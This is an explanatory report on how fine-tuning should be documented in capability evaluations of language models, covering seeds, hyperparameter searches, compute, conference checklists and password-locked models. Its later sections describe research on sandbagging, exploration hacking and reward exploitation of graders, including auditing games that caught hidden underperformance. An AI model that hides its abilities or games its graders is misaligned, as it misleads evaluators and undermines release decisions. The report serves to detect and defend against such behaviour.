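# Reporting standards for fine-tuning protocols in capability evaluations

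## What fine-tuning adds to a capability evaluation, and what a report has to record

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it does in ordinary use. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these tests on language models, especially for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Developers usually publish the results in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and the tests run on it.

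Evaluators cannot stage the harm itself, so they test the model on a proxy task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the usual sequence: the evaluator specifies the risk, builds a proxy task that resembles it, gets the best performance out of the model on that task, and extrapolates back to the risk. The third step is called capability elicitation. It covers any work on a trained model (prompting, tools, further training) that brings out abilities the model does not show by default.

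Work to draw out a model's abilities can change a result greatly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests on finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. A later project gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The 5% figure reflected under-elicitation, meaning that the test measured less ability than the model would show with reasonable further effort.

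### Why evaluators train a model before testing it

Unlike better prompts and tools, fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. One reason to fine-tune before a test is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal reveals little about ability. Another is that a model may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability because it is being tested. Training that rewards good performance works against this.

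The most direct reason to fine-tune a model in a capability evaluation is that an attacker may do the same. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss as a capable adversary would, a practice they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Some researchers try to build safeguards that survive such training, a property they call tamper resistance. Measuring it also requires fine-tuning the model to see which suppressed capabilities return.

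Evaluators fine-tune models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, so somebody has to supply good ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for the good ones, so the evaluator needs only a set of tasks and a way to score attempts. For example, a program that checks whether an exploit worked can score attempts even if nobody on the team could have written the exploit.

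*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out that supervised fine-tuning may not generalize from the examples to new problems, and that a model may never produce the good behaviour that reinforcement learning is supposed to reward. Even expert examples can be unsuitable for training. Redwood Research mentions that AI agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did on a set of research-engineering tasks. A model trained to imitate the experts might lose a strategy that suits it better than theirs.

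Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it answers well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring those answers out. A request to translate like a professional is a reasonable prompt, but a request with a French-English dictionary pasted into it is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. Similarly, fine-tuning on a few examples may reveal a skill the model already had, while a very large run can teach it a new one. This distinction matters less for misuse, since an attacker gains as much from a taught skill as from a revealed one. But it matters a great deal whether the attacker could obtain the same data and pay for the same training, which can't be determined from the score alone.

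### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to measure how well it can find security flaws in software, and reports that it solves 40% of test problems. To interpret that result, a reader needs to know what the team decided about five things: the source and size of the data, the hyperparameters, the seeds, the selection procedure, and the amount of compute used.

The team begins with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one moment of its training. It can usually choose among several, such as the model before it was trained to follow instructions, the finished product, which refuses some requests, or a "helpful-only" version without those refusals. If the team chooses poorly, it may spend part of its effort fixing problems that a better checkpoint would have avoided. A score of 40% doesn't show whether this happened, so readers need to know which checkpoint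 the team used to make sense of the rest of the record.

The report also has to record data provenance, meaning where the training examples came from, who or what wrote them, and how the team filtered them. Five hundred solutions by professional security researchers differ as training data from five hundred that a weaker model generated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, accepts fine-tuning as evidence of adequate elicitation but warns that better demonstrations can produce better performance. A low score may therefore reflect the examples rather than the model's abilities. For reinforcement learning, the report has to give the same information about the tasks and the rule that assigns rewards. The reader also has to know that the training data contained no test problems or near copies of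 them, because otherwise a high score may reflect memorization.

Next the team chooses the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model), the batch size and the number of steps. Some obscure settings matter a lot. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with one program generating the answers and another updating the model. Small rounding differences between the two programs distorted the updates. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision in both programs raised the projected long-run pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Several other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mostly affected how fast the model approached its long-run pass rate and had little effect on the pass rate itself.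 It would have been hard to guess in advance which settings would have which effect.

The team will probably train more than once, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can give different results. The seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, found significant variance from the seed on two standard collections of language tasks, both in overall scores and in which individual items a model got right. Reinforcement learning adds more chance, because the model samples its own attempts throughout training. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward and different seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant by its own controls, so a team that stopped after one run could have confidently reported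 either a positive or a negative effect. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, but these results show that relying on one seed is unsafe.

A team that has saved several checkpoints from each of several runs picks one to report, using a rule called the selection procedure. Picking the best is reasonable, since an attacker would also keep the best model, but it can inflate the reported score, depending on why the scores differ. If ten runs differ only through normally distributed measurement noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will on average score about 7.7 points above the mean, and that advantage will vanish on fresh problems. If one seed really did produce a better model, its advantage will persist. The team can distinguish these cases with a held-out set, which consists of test items it used neither for training nor for choosing between runs. A reader who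 sees only the winning score cannot know whether the team had such a set or how many runs it chose from.

Scores on the final test also vary by chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine small fine-tuned models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used in testing. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on tests of 30 or 40 problems, where a single answer moves the score by about 3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, shifted results by up to 15%, and moving one model between computer clusters shifted them by up to 8%. The paper recommends averaging over at least ten runs. Larger tests need fewer runs, but a score from a single pass over 30 problems is imprecise however well the model was trained.

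Compute spent, the amount of calculation the work consumed, accumulates over all these steps. It should include the discarded runs, since a team that reports only the winning run makes the result look cheaper to reach than it was. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues describe the relation between compute and score with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

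Here *R(C)* is the pass rate after compute *C*, *R*₀ the starting pass rate, *A* the ceiling, *C*mid the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* the steepness of the curve. The model improves slowly, then fast, then levels off. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely.

Suppose a model starts at 0.20, with a ceiling of 0.60 and *B* equal to 1. A team that stops at a quarter of *C*mid gets a fifth of the possible gain and reports 0.28. If the level of concern is 0.50, the model looks well within the safe range, yet someone with twelve times the compute would reach that level using the same data and settings. Stopping early seems to be normal. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically lies far beyond what most compute-limited runs can reach, and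 that within their range the score rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. Extrapolating from a short run helps somewhat. The same paper found it highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, and less so for coding and planning, but twice the compute is far short of the twelvefold increase in this example. Short runs are also not a safe way to choose a method, because Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better at small budgets can be worse at large ones.

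### Why a low score needs more explaining than a high one

If the fine-tuned model solves problems that were absent from its training data, the ability can be achieved through fine-tuning. Readers can conclude this without knowing the settings, but they need the settings to judge how much effort the result took and who else could obtain it. If the model fails, the test shows only that this much effort, with this data and these settings, was not enough.

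Barnett and Thiergart argue that success on a task sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but failure sets no upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was the best possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed, likewise states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It recommends that evaluation reports document the elicitation procedure, among other things.

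Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, but the bound applies only to particular models in a particular deployment. Where the danger comes from people, the evaluators must also be at least as capable as the adversaries they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors may well be more capable than the likely pool of lone terrorists, but they will not match the whole machine-learning research community, and Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably cannot construct a stand-in for that community. Barnett and Thiergart likewise allow that misuse evaluations could work in principle if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but add that evaluators and attackers are in nearly the same position once the weights are public.

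So the disagreement is narrower than it appears from the definitions, and is mostly about whether an evaluator's results can show what an attacker could achieve in a given case. This is easier for a closed model with well-guarded weights, because the evaluators can fine-tune it and outsiders cannot. It is harder for an open-weight model, because methods keep improving after release and the developer cannot recall the weights.

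There is no agreed standard for how much elicitation effort is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at what a motivated bad actor would carry out, but says that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of elicitation remains an open question. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A claim that a model is safe therefore has to specify roughly how much data, skill and compute the attacker is assumed to have, and it is only as strong as the elicitation effort behind it. Without a description of that effort, the claim is only about a testing configuration, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues of capability claims in general.

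### Repeating a result, confirming it and judging the effort

Readers want a record of fine-tuning for different purposes, and a disclosure that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Established terms cover some of these purposes. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for getting consistent results from a new study of the same question with its own data. Some fields use the words differently, sometimes swapping the two meanings, so plain descriptions are safer.

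Repeating a run exactly checks for mistakes and misreporting. It requires the original files, the code, every setting and the random seed, and even then the results may not match exactly, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. Reaching the same finding independently is a stronger test of whether the finding is true. A second team doing this writes its own code and may gather its own examples, so it needs a good description more than it needs the files.

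Reproducibility does not establish whether the fine-tuning effort was adequate. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and sorted the field's concerns into eight topics, from repeatability to the maintenance of old code. None of the eight covers whether experimenters tried hard enough to get a high score. Ordinary research has little need for that check, because researchers want their methods to do well and reviewers look for exaggeration. But a developer hoping to release a model benefits from a low score on a capability evaluation. If that developer put too little effort into fine-tuning, another team could reproduce the result exactly without learning what a determined attacker would achieve.

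| | To repeat the run | To reach the finding independently | To judge the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance and size | The files themselves | Sources, authors, filtering, number of examples | How the examples compare with what an attacker could gather |
| Hyperparameters | Every value, with software and hardware | The method and main values | The range of values the team tried |
| Seeds | The seed of the reported run | Number of seeds and spread of scores | The same, with the best score reached |
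| Selection procedure | Which checkpoint the team reported | The rule, and the data it was applied to | The rule, with the number and scores of discarded runs |
| Compute spent | Follows from the settings | Approximate size of the reported run | Total including the search, and whether scores were still rising |

Much of the right-hand column consists of counts, ranges and totals. A team could publish these without releasing any training examples, which matters when the examples concern pathogens or working exploits. Data quality is harder to summarize, since "expert-written" can describe examples of very different quality, so someone has to inspect them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls for independent review of the elicitation report together with transcripts of individual runs. Where the public cannot see such material, a third-party attestation can partly replace it. This is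 a published statement in which an outside body confirms that it has seen the withheld details and reports what it concluded from them.

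## Machine-learning checklists: reporting the search as well as the best run

Machine-learning conferences already ask for much of this record on checklists that authors submit with their papers. The checklists were a response to concern that other researchers often could not repeat published results. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, attribute the problem to vague descriptions of training, missing code and selective reporting, among other causes. They cite an attempt to replicate 255 papers, of which 63.5% were replicated successfully. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, but a gap that wide suggests many papers also left out something essential.

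### From the first checklist to the current one

Pineau's checklist first appeared in late 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. After a trial with that year's accepted papers, the organisers required all authors to complete it for the 2019 conference, once at submission and again with the final version. One item covers the range of hyperparameters considered, the method of choosing the best configuration and the values behind the reported results. Others cover the collection and exclusion of data, the exact number of evaluation runs, error bars and computing infrastructure. Authors also have to explain how they divided their examples into training, validation and test sets. (Validation data are the items that researchers use to choose between runs.)

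The 2019 list has no item for the number of training runs. The *Reproducibility Checklist* that NAACL, a computational-linguistics conference, used in 2021 includes one for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in any hyperparameter search.

It is hard to tell from the 2019 data whether the checklist changed what papers disclosed. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, but the conference also introduced a code-sharing policy that year. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019 with its own policy. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers. The evidence is better in medicine, where a review they cite found that a checklist for randomized trials made reports more complete.

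The answers were also somewhat unreliable. About 40% of authors said they had provided code at submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. In 36% of submissions, authors marked error bars as not applicable, although only 9% gave theory as their main subject. When asked by the organisers, 34% of reviewers said the answers had helped them evaluate a paper.

In 2021 the conference introduced a broader Paper Checklist, which covered research ethics and societal impact as well as reproducibility. NeurIPS (2021) presented it as a response to authors who wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook still requires the checklist, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question. According to the NeurIPS paper template, a "no" is acceptable with a proper justification, such as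 that error bars would take too much computation.

Under the current NeurIPS guidelines, authors should provide the data and code behind the main results, with the exact command that reproduces them. They may decline because the code is proprietary, but they must still offer some reasonable way to check the result, such as access to a hosted model. They should also report the data splits, the hyperparameters and how they chose them. Authors who report error bars must specify what varied between runs (the initialization or the data split, for example), how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

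The compute question comes closest to covering the search behind a result. Authors should give the hardware, the compute for each run and an estimate of the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed runs. However, the guidelines no longer mention the range of hyperparameters considered, and they have no question about how many configurations the authors tried.

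### The best score as a function of the number of runs

A paper can therefore satisfy the checklist and still not show how much of a score came from the search. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) examined how common this was in 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on natural language processing. Of these papers, 92% described the data splits and 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters. Only 14% described the search strategy, 10% gave the number of configurations tried, and 8% gave the bounds of the search. These papers predate the NeurIPS checklist, so repeating the count on later papers would be a fairly direct way to measure what checklists have changed.

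Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected score of the best run as a function of the number of configurations tried. A team that has tried 50 configurations can use its existing scores to estimate what it would have reached with 5 or 20, without further training.

Let *V* be the score of one randomly chosen configuration, and suppose that a team tries *n* of them independently. The best score is at most *v* only if all *n* scores are at most *v*, which has probability *P*(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all *n* scores are below *v* leaves the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. The expected best score is the sum of the possible scores weighted by these probabilities:

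$$E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\left(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right)$$

Suppose that five fine-tuning runs score 40, 42, 45, 50 and 58 on a validation set, and the team estimates that each score has a probability of 1/5. For *n* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean, 47.0. For *n* = 2, both scores fall below 58 with probability (4/5)², or 16/25, so the best is 58 with probability 9/25. The same calculation gives 7/25 for a best score of 50, 5/25 for 45, 3/25 for 42 and 1/25 for 40. The expected best is therefore 50.5. For *n* = 5, it is 55.0. A reader who sees only the 58 cannot tell that a single run would have scored 11 points lower on average.

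The size of the search can also determine which method looks better. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of a convolutional neural network and logistic regression, a much simpler method, to classify sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score in searches of up to about 10 configurations, and the neural network did in larger searches. In another comparison, the best way of using a pretrained language model depended on whether the researcher had two hours, a day or ten days of computing time.

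They also estimated how much searching might have been needed to reach published scores. For one well-known question-answering model, a random search needed about 55 trials and 18 days of GPU time before its expected best score matched the published one. The original paper mentioned no such search. The original researchers may have needed fewer trials because they had good intuitions about the settings, but a newcomer would not have known how much computing time to budget.

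The formula assumes the team chose its configurations at random. If the team adjusts the settings by hand after seeing each result, later runs depend on earlier ones and the formula no longer applies. In that case, a list of all the runs in order is more informative than the curve. The curve also ends at the number of configurations the team tried, and Dodge and colleagues make no claim about larger searches.

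### A dispute about bias

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average whenever *n* is greater than 1 and the scores vary. Using the formula amounts to drawing from the observed scores with replacement, so the same run can come up twice. With the five scores above and *n* = 5, about a third of such draws miss the 58 altogether. Tang and colleagues propose averaging the best score over all sets of *n* different runs instead, which removes the bias. Both methods can be applied to the same five scores:

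| Number of runs (*n*) | Original formula | Unbiased version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| 3 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| 5 | 55.0 | 58.0 |

The bias can change a conclusion. In a simulation that Tang and colleagues built from real search results, with 25 runs per method, the original formula on average ranked two document classifiers in the wrong order for budgets of 20 to 25 runs. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to make confidence intervals by resampling the observed scores. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time once *n* reached 20.

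In their reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accept that the formula is biased but point out that an unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in any one search. At *n* = 5 in the table, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, which one lucky run can raise. In simulated searches of 30 runs, the original formula had the lowest mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) of the three estimators they compared.

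Dodge and colleagues then ran 100 trials of each of two sentiment classifiers and repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials to simulate smaller searches. The unbiased estimator picked the worse classifier more often than either biased estimator did, so they still recommend the 2019 formula.

This is a fairly convincing reply when the aim is to compare two research methods. It is less convincing when the aim is to measure a dangerous ability, because mean squared error penalizes an estimate 3 points too low as much as one 3 points too high, though the consequences may be very different. Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing every score, so that readers can calculate whichever estimate they prefer.

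### How much seeds and settings change a result

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured what a search over random seeds alone could achieve. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, 2,100 times across four language tasks with every hyperparameter fixed. One seed set the starting weights of the final layer, which held only 0.0006% of the model's parameters, and another set the order of the training data. They ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on three tasks and 15 of each kind on the fourth.

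The best run scored 77.3% on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, while two earlier papers using the same model and setup reported 70.0% and 70.4%. The best BERT run on a paraphrase task beat the published scores of three newer models. The two kinds of seed contributed about equally to the variation, and the expected best score was still rising when the search ended. Some runs failed, doing about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

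Part of these gains may be luck, because Dodge and colleagues reported scores on the same validation items they used to pick the best runs, and the sentence task had only 277 items. But picking the best runs cannot explain how widely the runs differed. The standard deviation of scores was roughly 7 percentage points on that task, which had about 2,500 training examples, and about 0.3 points on the largest task, which had 67,000. A capability evaluation that relies on a few hundred expert demonstrations is closer to the smaller task. The size of the effect may differ for current models, because BERT is old and evaluators now usually don't add a new final layer. However, seeds also matter in tests of safeguards against fine-tuning.

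The choice of hyperparameters can change which of two training datasets appears better. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) compared LIMA and Alpaca-Longest, two sets of 1,000 examples that teach a model to follow instructions. People curated LIMA for quality and diversity, while Alpaca-Longest consists of the 1,000 longest entries in a larger collection. An earlier paper had found Alpaca-Longest better. Moon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on each set under 16 settings, combining two values each for the learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs (passes through the training data). GPT-4o then judged which model gave better answers on three sets of test prompts.

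Moon and colleagues name five settings under which a researcher could report that Alpaca-Longest was better than LIMA, and two under which the researcher could report the reverse. The settings also made a large difference within each dataset. On one set of 180 prompts, a model trained on LIMA under one setting won 27 times and lost 146 times against a model trained on LIMA under another.

At the best settings that Moon and colleagues tested, Alpaca-Longest came out ahead, as the earlier paper had found, so a modest search was enough to support one of the two verdicts over the other. They recommend that researchers compare datasets at the best settings they can find for each, or at least justify the settings they use.

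The best settings were also far from the usual ones. Of ten earlier studies that trained the same model on about 1,000 examples, seven used three epochs. Moon and colleagues got much better results with 15, and they suggest that many published scores come from undertrained models. This finding matters more for capability evaluations than the reversal does, because an evaluator who followed precedent and used three epochs would have underestimated the model.

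Reinforcement learning has a similar problem: some reported gains disappear when other researchers measure them. Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose tests of chance variation in scoring were discussed earlier, also re-tested published models under a single procedure. They tuned the sampling settings for each method and averaged scores over ten seeds on the smaller mathematics tests and three on the larger ones. The original papers' procedures had differed widely, generating anywhere from 1 to 64 answers per problem.

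Several of these models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning on three tests. In the re-test, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024. The largest gain over the starting model, 2.6 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points, calculated from the published standard deviations.

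Other gains were real but narrower than they had seemed. FastCuRL reached 36.3% on AIME 2024, but most of its advantage did not carry over to the 2025 competition. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the 2024 test. DeepScaleR improved on both, from 28.7% to 37.0% on the 2024 problems and from 22.3% to 30.3% on the 2025 ones.

Reinforcement learning was more effective on models with less prior training. One method raised a 7-billion-parameter base model from 64.3% to 79.4% on a 500-problem test. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models gave the most reliable gains. For example, OpenThinker raised another 7-billion-parameter model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025.

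The seeds in this study affected only the testing. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model as its developers had released it, so their results show whether that model was better, but not whether a second training run with the same method would have produced a similar one. A capability evaluation has to account for variation in both training and testing. Evaluators who train one model and test it ten times will know that model's score quite precisely but still know little about how a model from another training run would score.

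### Overstated gains and understated abilities

Checklist authors were mostly trying to stop researchers from claiming too much. Pineau and colleagues mention both conclusions that go beyond the evidence and the field's bias towards publishing positive results. Some of this protection is useful in safety evaluations too, but the usual remedies for exaggeration do little to stop a developer from understating what its model can do.

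In a research paper, reporting the mean of 47 usefully corrects a headline score of 58, because the mean shows what a typical run achieves. But an attacker would keep the best of the five models. If that model also does well on fresh problems, the mean understates the danger by 11 points, and a developer who stopped after a first run that scored 40 would understate it by 18.

Repeating the final test more times doesn't help either. It makes a badly trained model's score more precise, but no closer to what the model could score after better training.

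The rule in Dodge and colleagues (2019) for comparing methods with unequal budgets is more useful. If the method with the smaller search wins, a larger search would only have increased its lead, but if it loses, the cause may be the method or the budget. In a safety evaluation, the evaluators may well have a smaller budget than an attacker, and they compare the model with a level of ability that would cause concern. If the model falls short of that level after three runs, three may have been too few, so the evaluators have to explain why an attacker would not search further.

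A developer could meet every NeurIPS requirement on settings and still leave this question open. It could list all its hyperparameters, explain that it took them from earlier papers, and add correct error bars. Readers would learn how it trained the model, but would have no reason to think it had trained the model well. A justified "no" on the checklist would leave the same gap. Skipping a larger search because it costs too much usually makes a comparison between methods uncertain, but in a safety evaluation, the untested settings may be the ones that would have revealed the dangerous ability.

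The NeurIPS question about preliminary and failed runs applies to capability evaluations almost unchanged. But reporting standards for dangerous capabilities, such as STREAM, also have to address why the evaluators stopped when they did, which conference reviewers seldom need to ask. A team that stopped because its last 20 configurations brought no improvement has given some evidence that it was near the limit of its method, whereas a team that stopped because the release date had arrived might have found a higher score with more time.

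## Locked models: how the source and number of training examples change the result

An evaluator who stops training a model usually can't tell how much more ability further training would have brought out. Researchers can measure this if they hide the ability themselves. They train a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Then they fine-tune this password-locked model without the password, and compare its new score with the score it gets when the prompt contains the password.

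Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the design in 2024, using open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters. They tested four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They used 40% of the problems to lock the model, 30% to recover the ability, 20% to test it, and 10% to train the weaker model. Without separate sets, the recovered score might have reflected training on the same problems during locking.

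### A few good examples or many poor ones

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On the multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorize. A report therefore has to give both the number of examples and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

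The model also saw a "single demonstration" at least 256 times, because for small datasets Greenblatt and colleagues set the number of passes so that it processed 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats. Three passes, the usual choice in the studies Moon and colleagues reviewed, might have recovered very little.

They chose among these three totals by average test score over three seeds, without a separate held-out set. This probably raised the scores slightly, but choosing among three options can't account for recoveries this large. They also reported that the whole project took about 4,000 training runs and 4,000 GPU-hours.

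The source of the examples mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a fairly weak model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below what it achieved with the password. Adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. An evaluator with no password to compare against would see the score level off and could easily conclude that the model had reached its limit.

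Correct demonstrations can also fail to restore a locked model's full performance. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, training on the reference answers never brought the model up to its password score. Training on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it very close. The strong model had improved through reinforcement learning, and its answers were probably easier for the locked model to reproduce.

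In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at ICML in 2026, researchers trained a model to underperform on mathematics, science and programming problems, then tried to recover its ability with only weaker models as supervisors. Demonstrations from a moderately weaker model recovered nearly all of that ability, while those from a much weaker model did not. Readers of a report therefore need to know more than that a weaker model wrote the examples. They need the model's name and, ideally, its own score on the task.

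### Where reinforcement learning succeeded and failed

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities without good demonstrations, using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes, if the locked model started out good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

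If a model starts out solving one problem in 100, its first 640 attempts will contain about six correct answers. If it starts out solving one in 100,000, there is roughly a 73% chance that all 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds will contain none. In that case, the training score would stay flat even if the model could solve most of the problems with a password. To interpret a failed run, readers need the starting pass rate and the number of attempts.

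A few demonstrations can make up for a model's poor initial performance. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed fewer training steps to reach a high score when they first trained the model on a few answers of intermediate quality. In the 2026 study of weak supervision, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the grader's mistakes. Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations before reinforcement learning recovered the ability even when the supervisor was much weaker, but this depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment.

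In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, but fine-tuning on example answers quickly recovered the abilities. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless evaluators have also fine-tuned the model on good demonstrations.

### An auditing game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. According to Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

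These experimenters knew that their models were hiding something. Evaluators normally don't know this, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one team could detect sandbagging in models prepared by another. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag on some tests, and the blue team had to identify those two. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training them, and two once it could fine-tune them.

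The blue team's best method was to take one problem from the test and fine-tune the model on a correct solution written by a version of Claude Opus. This exposed Cedar, a model that sandbagged on many tasks. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of cybersecurity exercises, and the blue team ran out of time before training on those. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

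However, the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so training had added over 20 points beyond what Oak was hiding. A reader who treated the whole gain from training as sandbagging would have badly overestimated it. Cedar also scored higher after training than with its password. The password score is therefore a useful reference point, but it doesn't show the most a model can do.

Training improved some honest models too. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, which kept the blue team wrongly suspicious of it. A trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions. Selection may explain part of these smaller gains, because the blue team reported whichever pass over the example gave the largest improvement on the test.

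The most misleading gains came in tic-tac-toe. Most models rose to nearly 100% after training on one game, because the opponent always responded the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The score was accurate for that opponent but was almost no evidence of skill at the game.

Training on a different task was less reliable. Training Cedar on a single science solution raised its score by 17 points on the cybersecurity exercises and by 41 in tic-tac-toe. But training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points and did not raise its cybersecurity score. An evaluator who avoided training directly on the dangerous task would have missed Oak's hidden cybersecurity ability.

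Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden abilities by training models to stop refusing requests. Taylor and colleagues got no improvement this way, and most scores fell. They point out that the earlier studies often used refusal data much more similar to the tests.

These experiments don't justify using a tiny dataset in a real evaluation. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Greenblatt and colleagues had also specially trained the hidden abilities, which may have made them easier to recover than abilities that are hard to elicit for ordinary reasons. When they locked small models from the start of training instead of afterwards, recovery took two to four times as much data.

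### What a report should record about the examples

The experiments justify a fairly short list of data fields:

| Field | What to record | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Distinct examples, tokens and passes | Whether more data or repetition might have raised the score |
| Author | Expert, stronger model, weaker model or the model itself, with the author's score on the task | Whether the examples set a ceiling |
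| Filtering | Number of candidates, rule for keeping them and number kept | Whether the rule removed the hardest or most useful examples |
| Closeness | Whether the examples share the test's task, subject and format | Whether training could reach an ability hidden on that task |
| Overlap | Method of comparison, threshold and items removed | Whether copying could explain the score |

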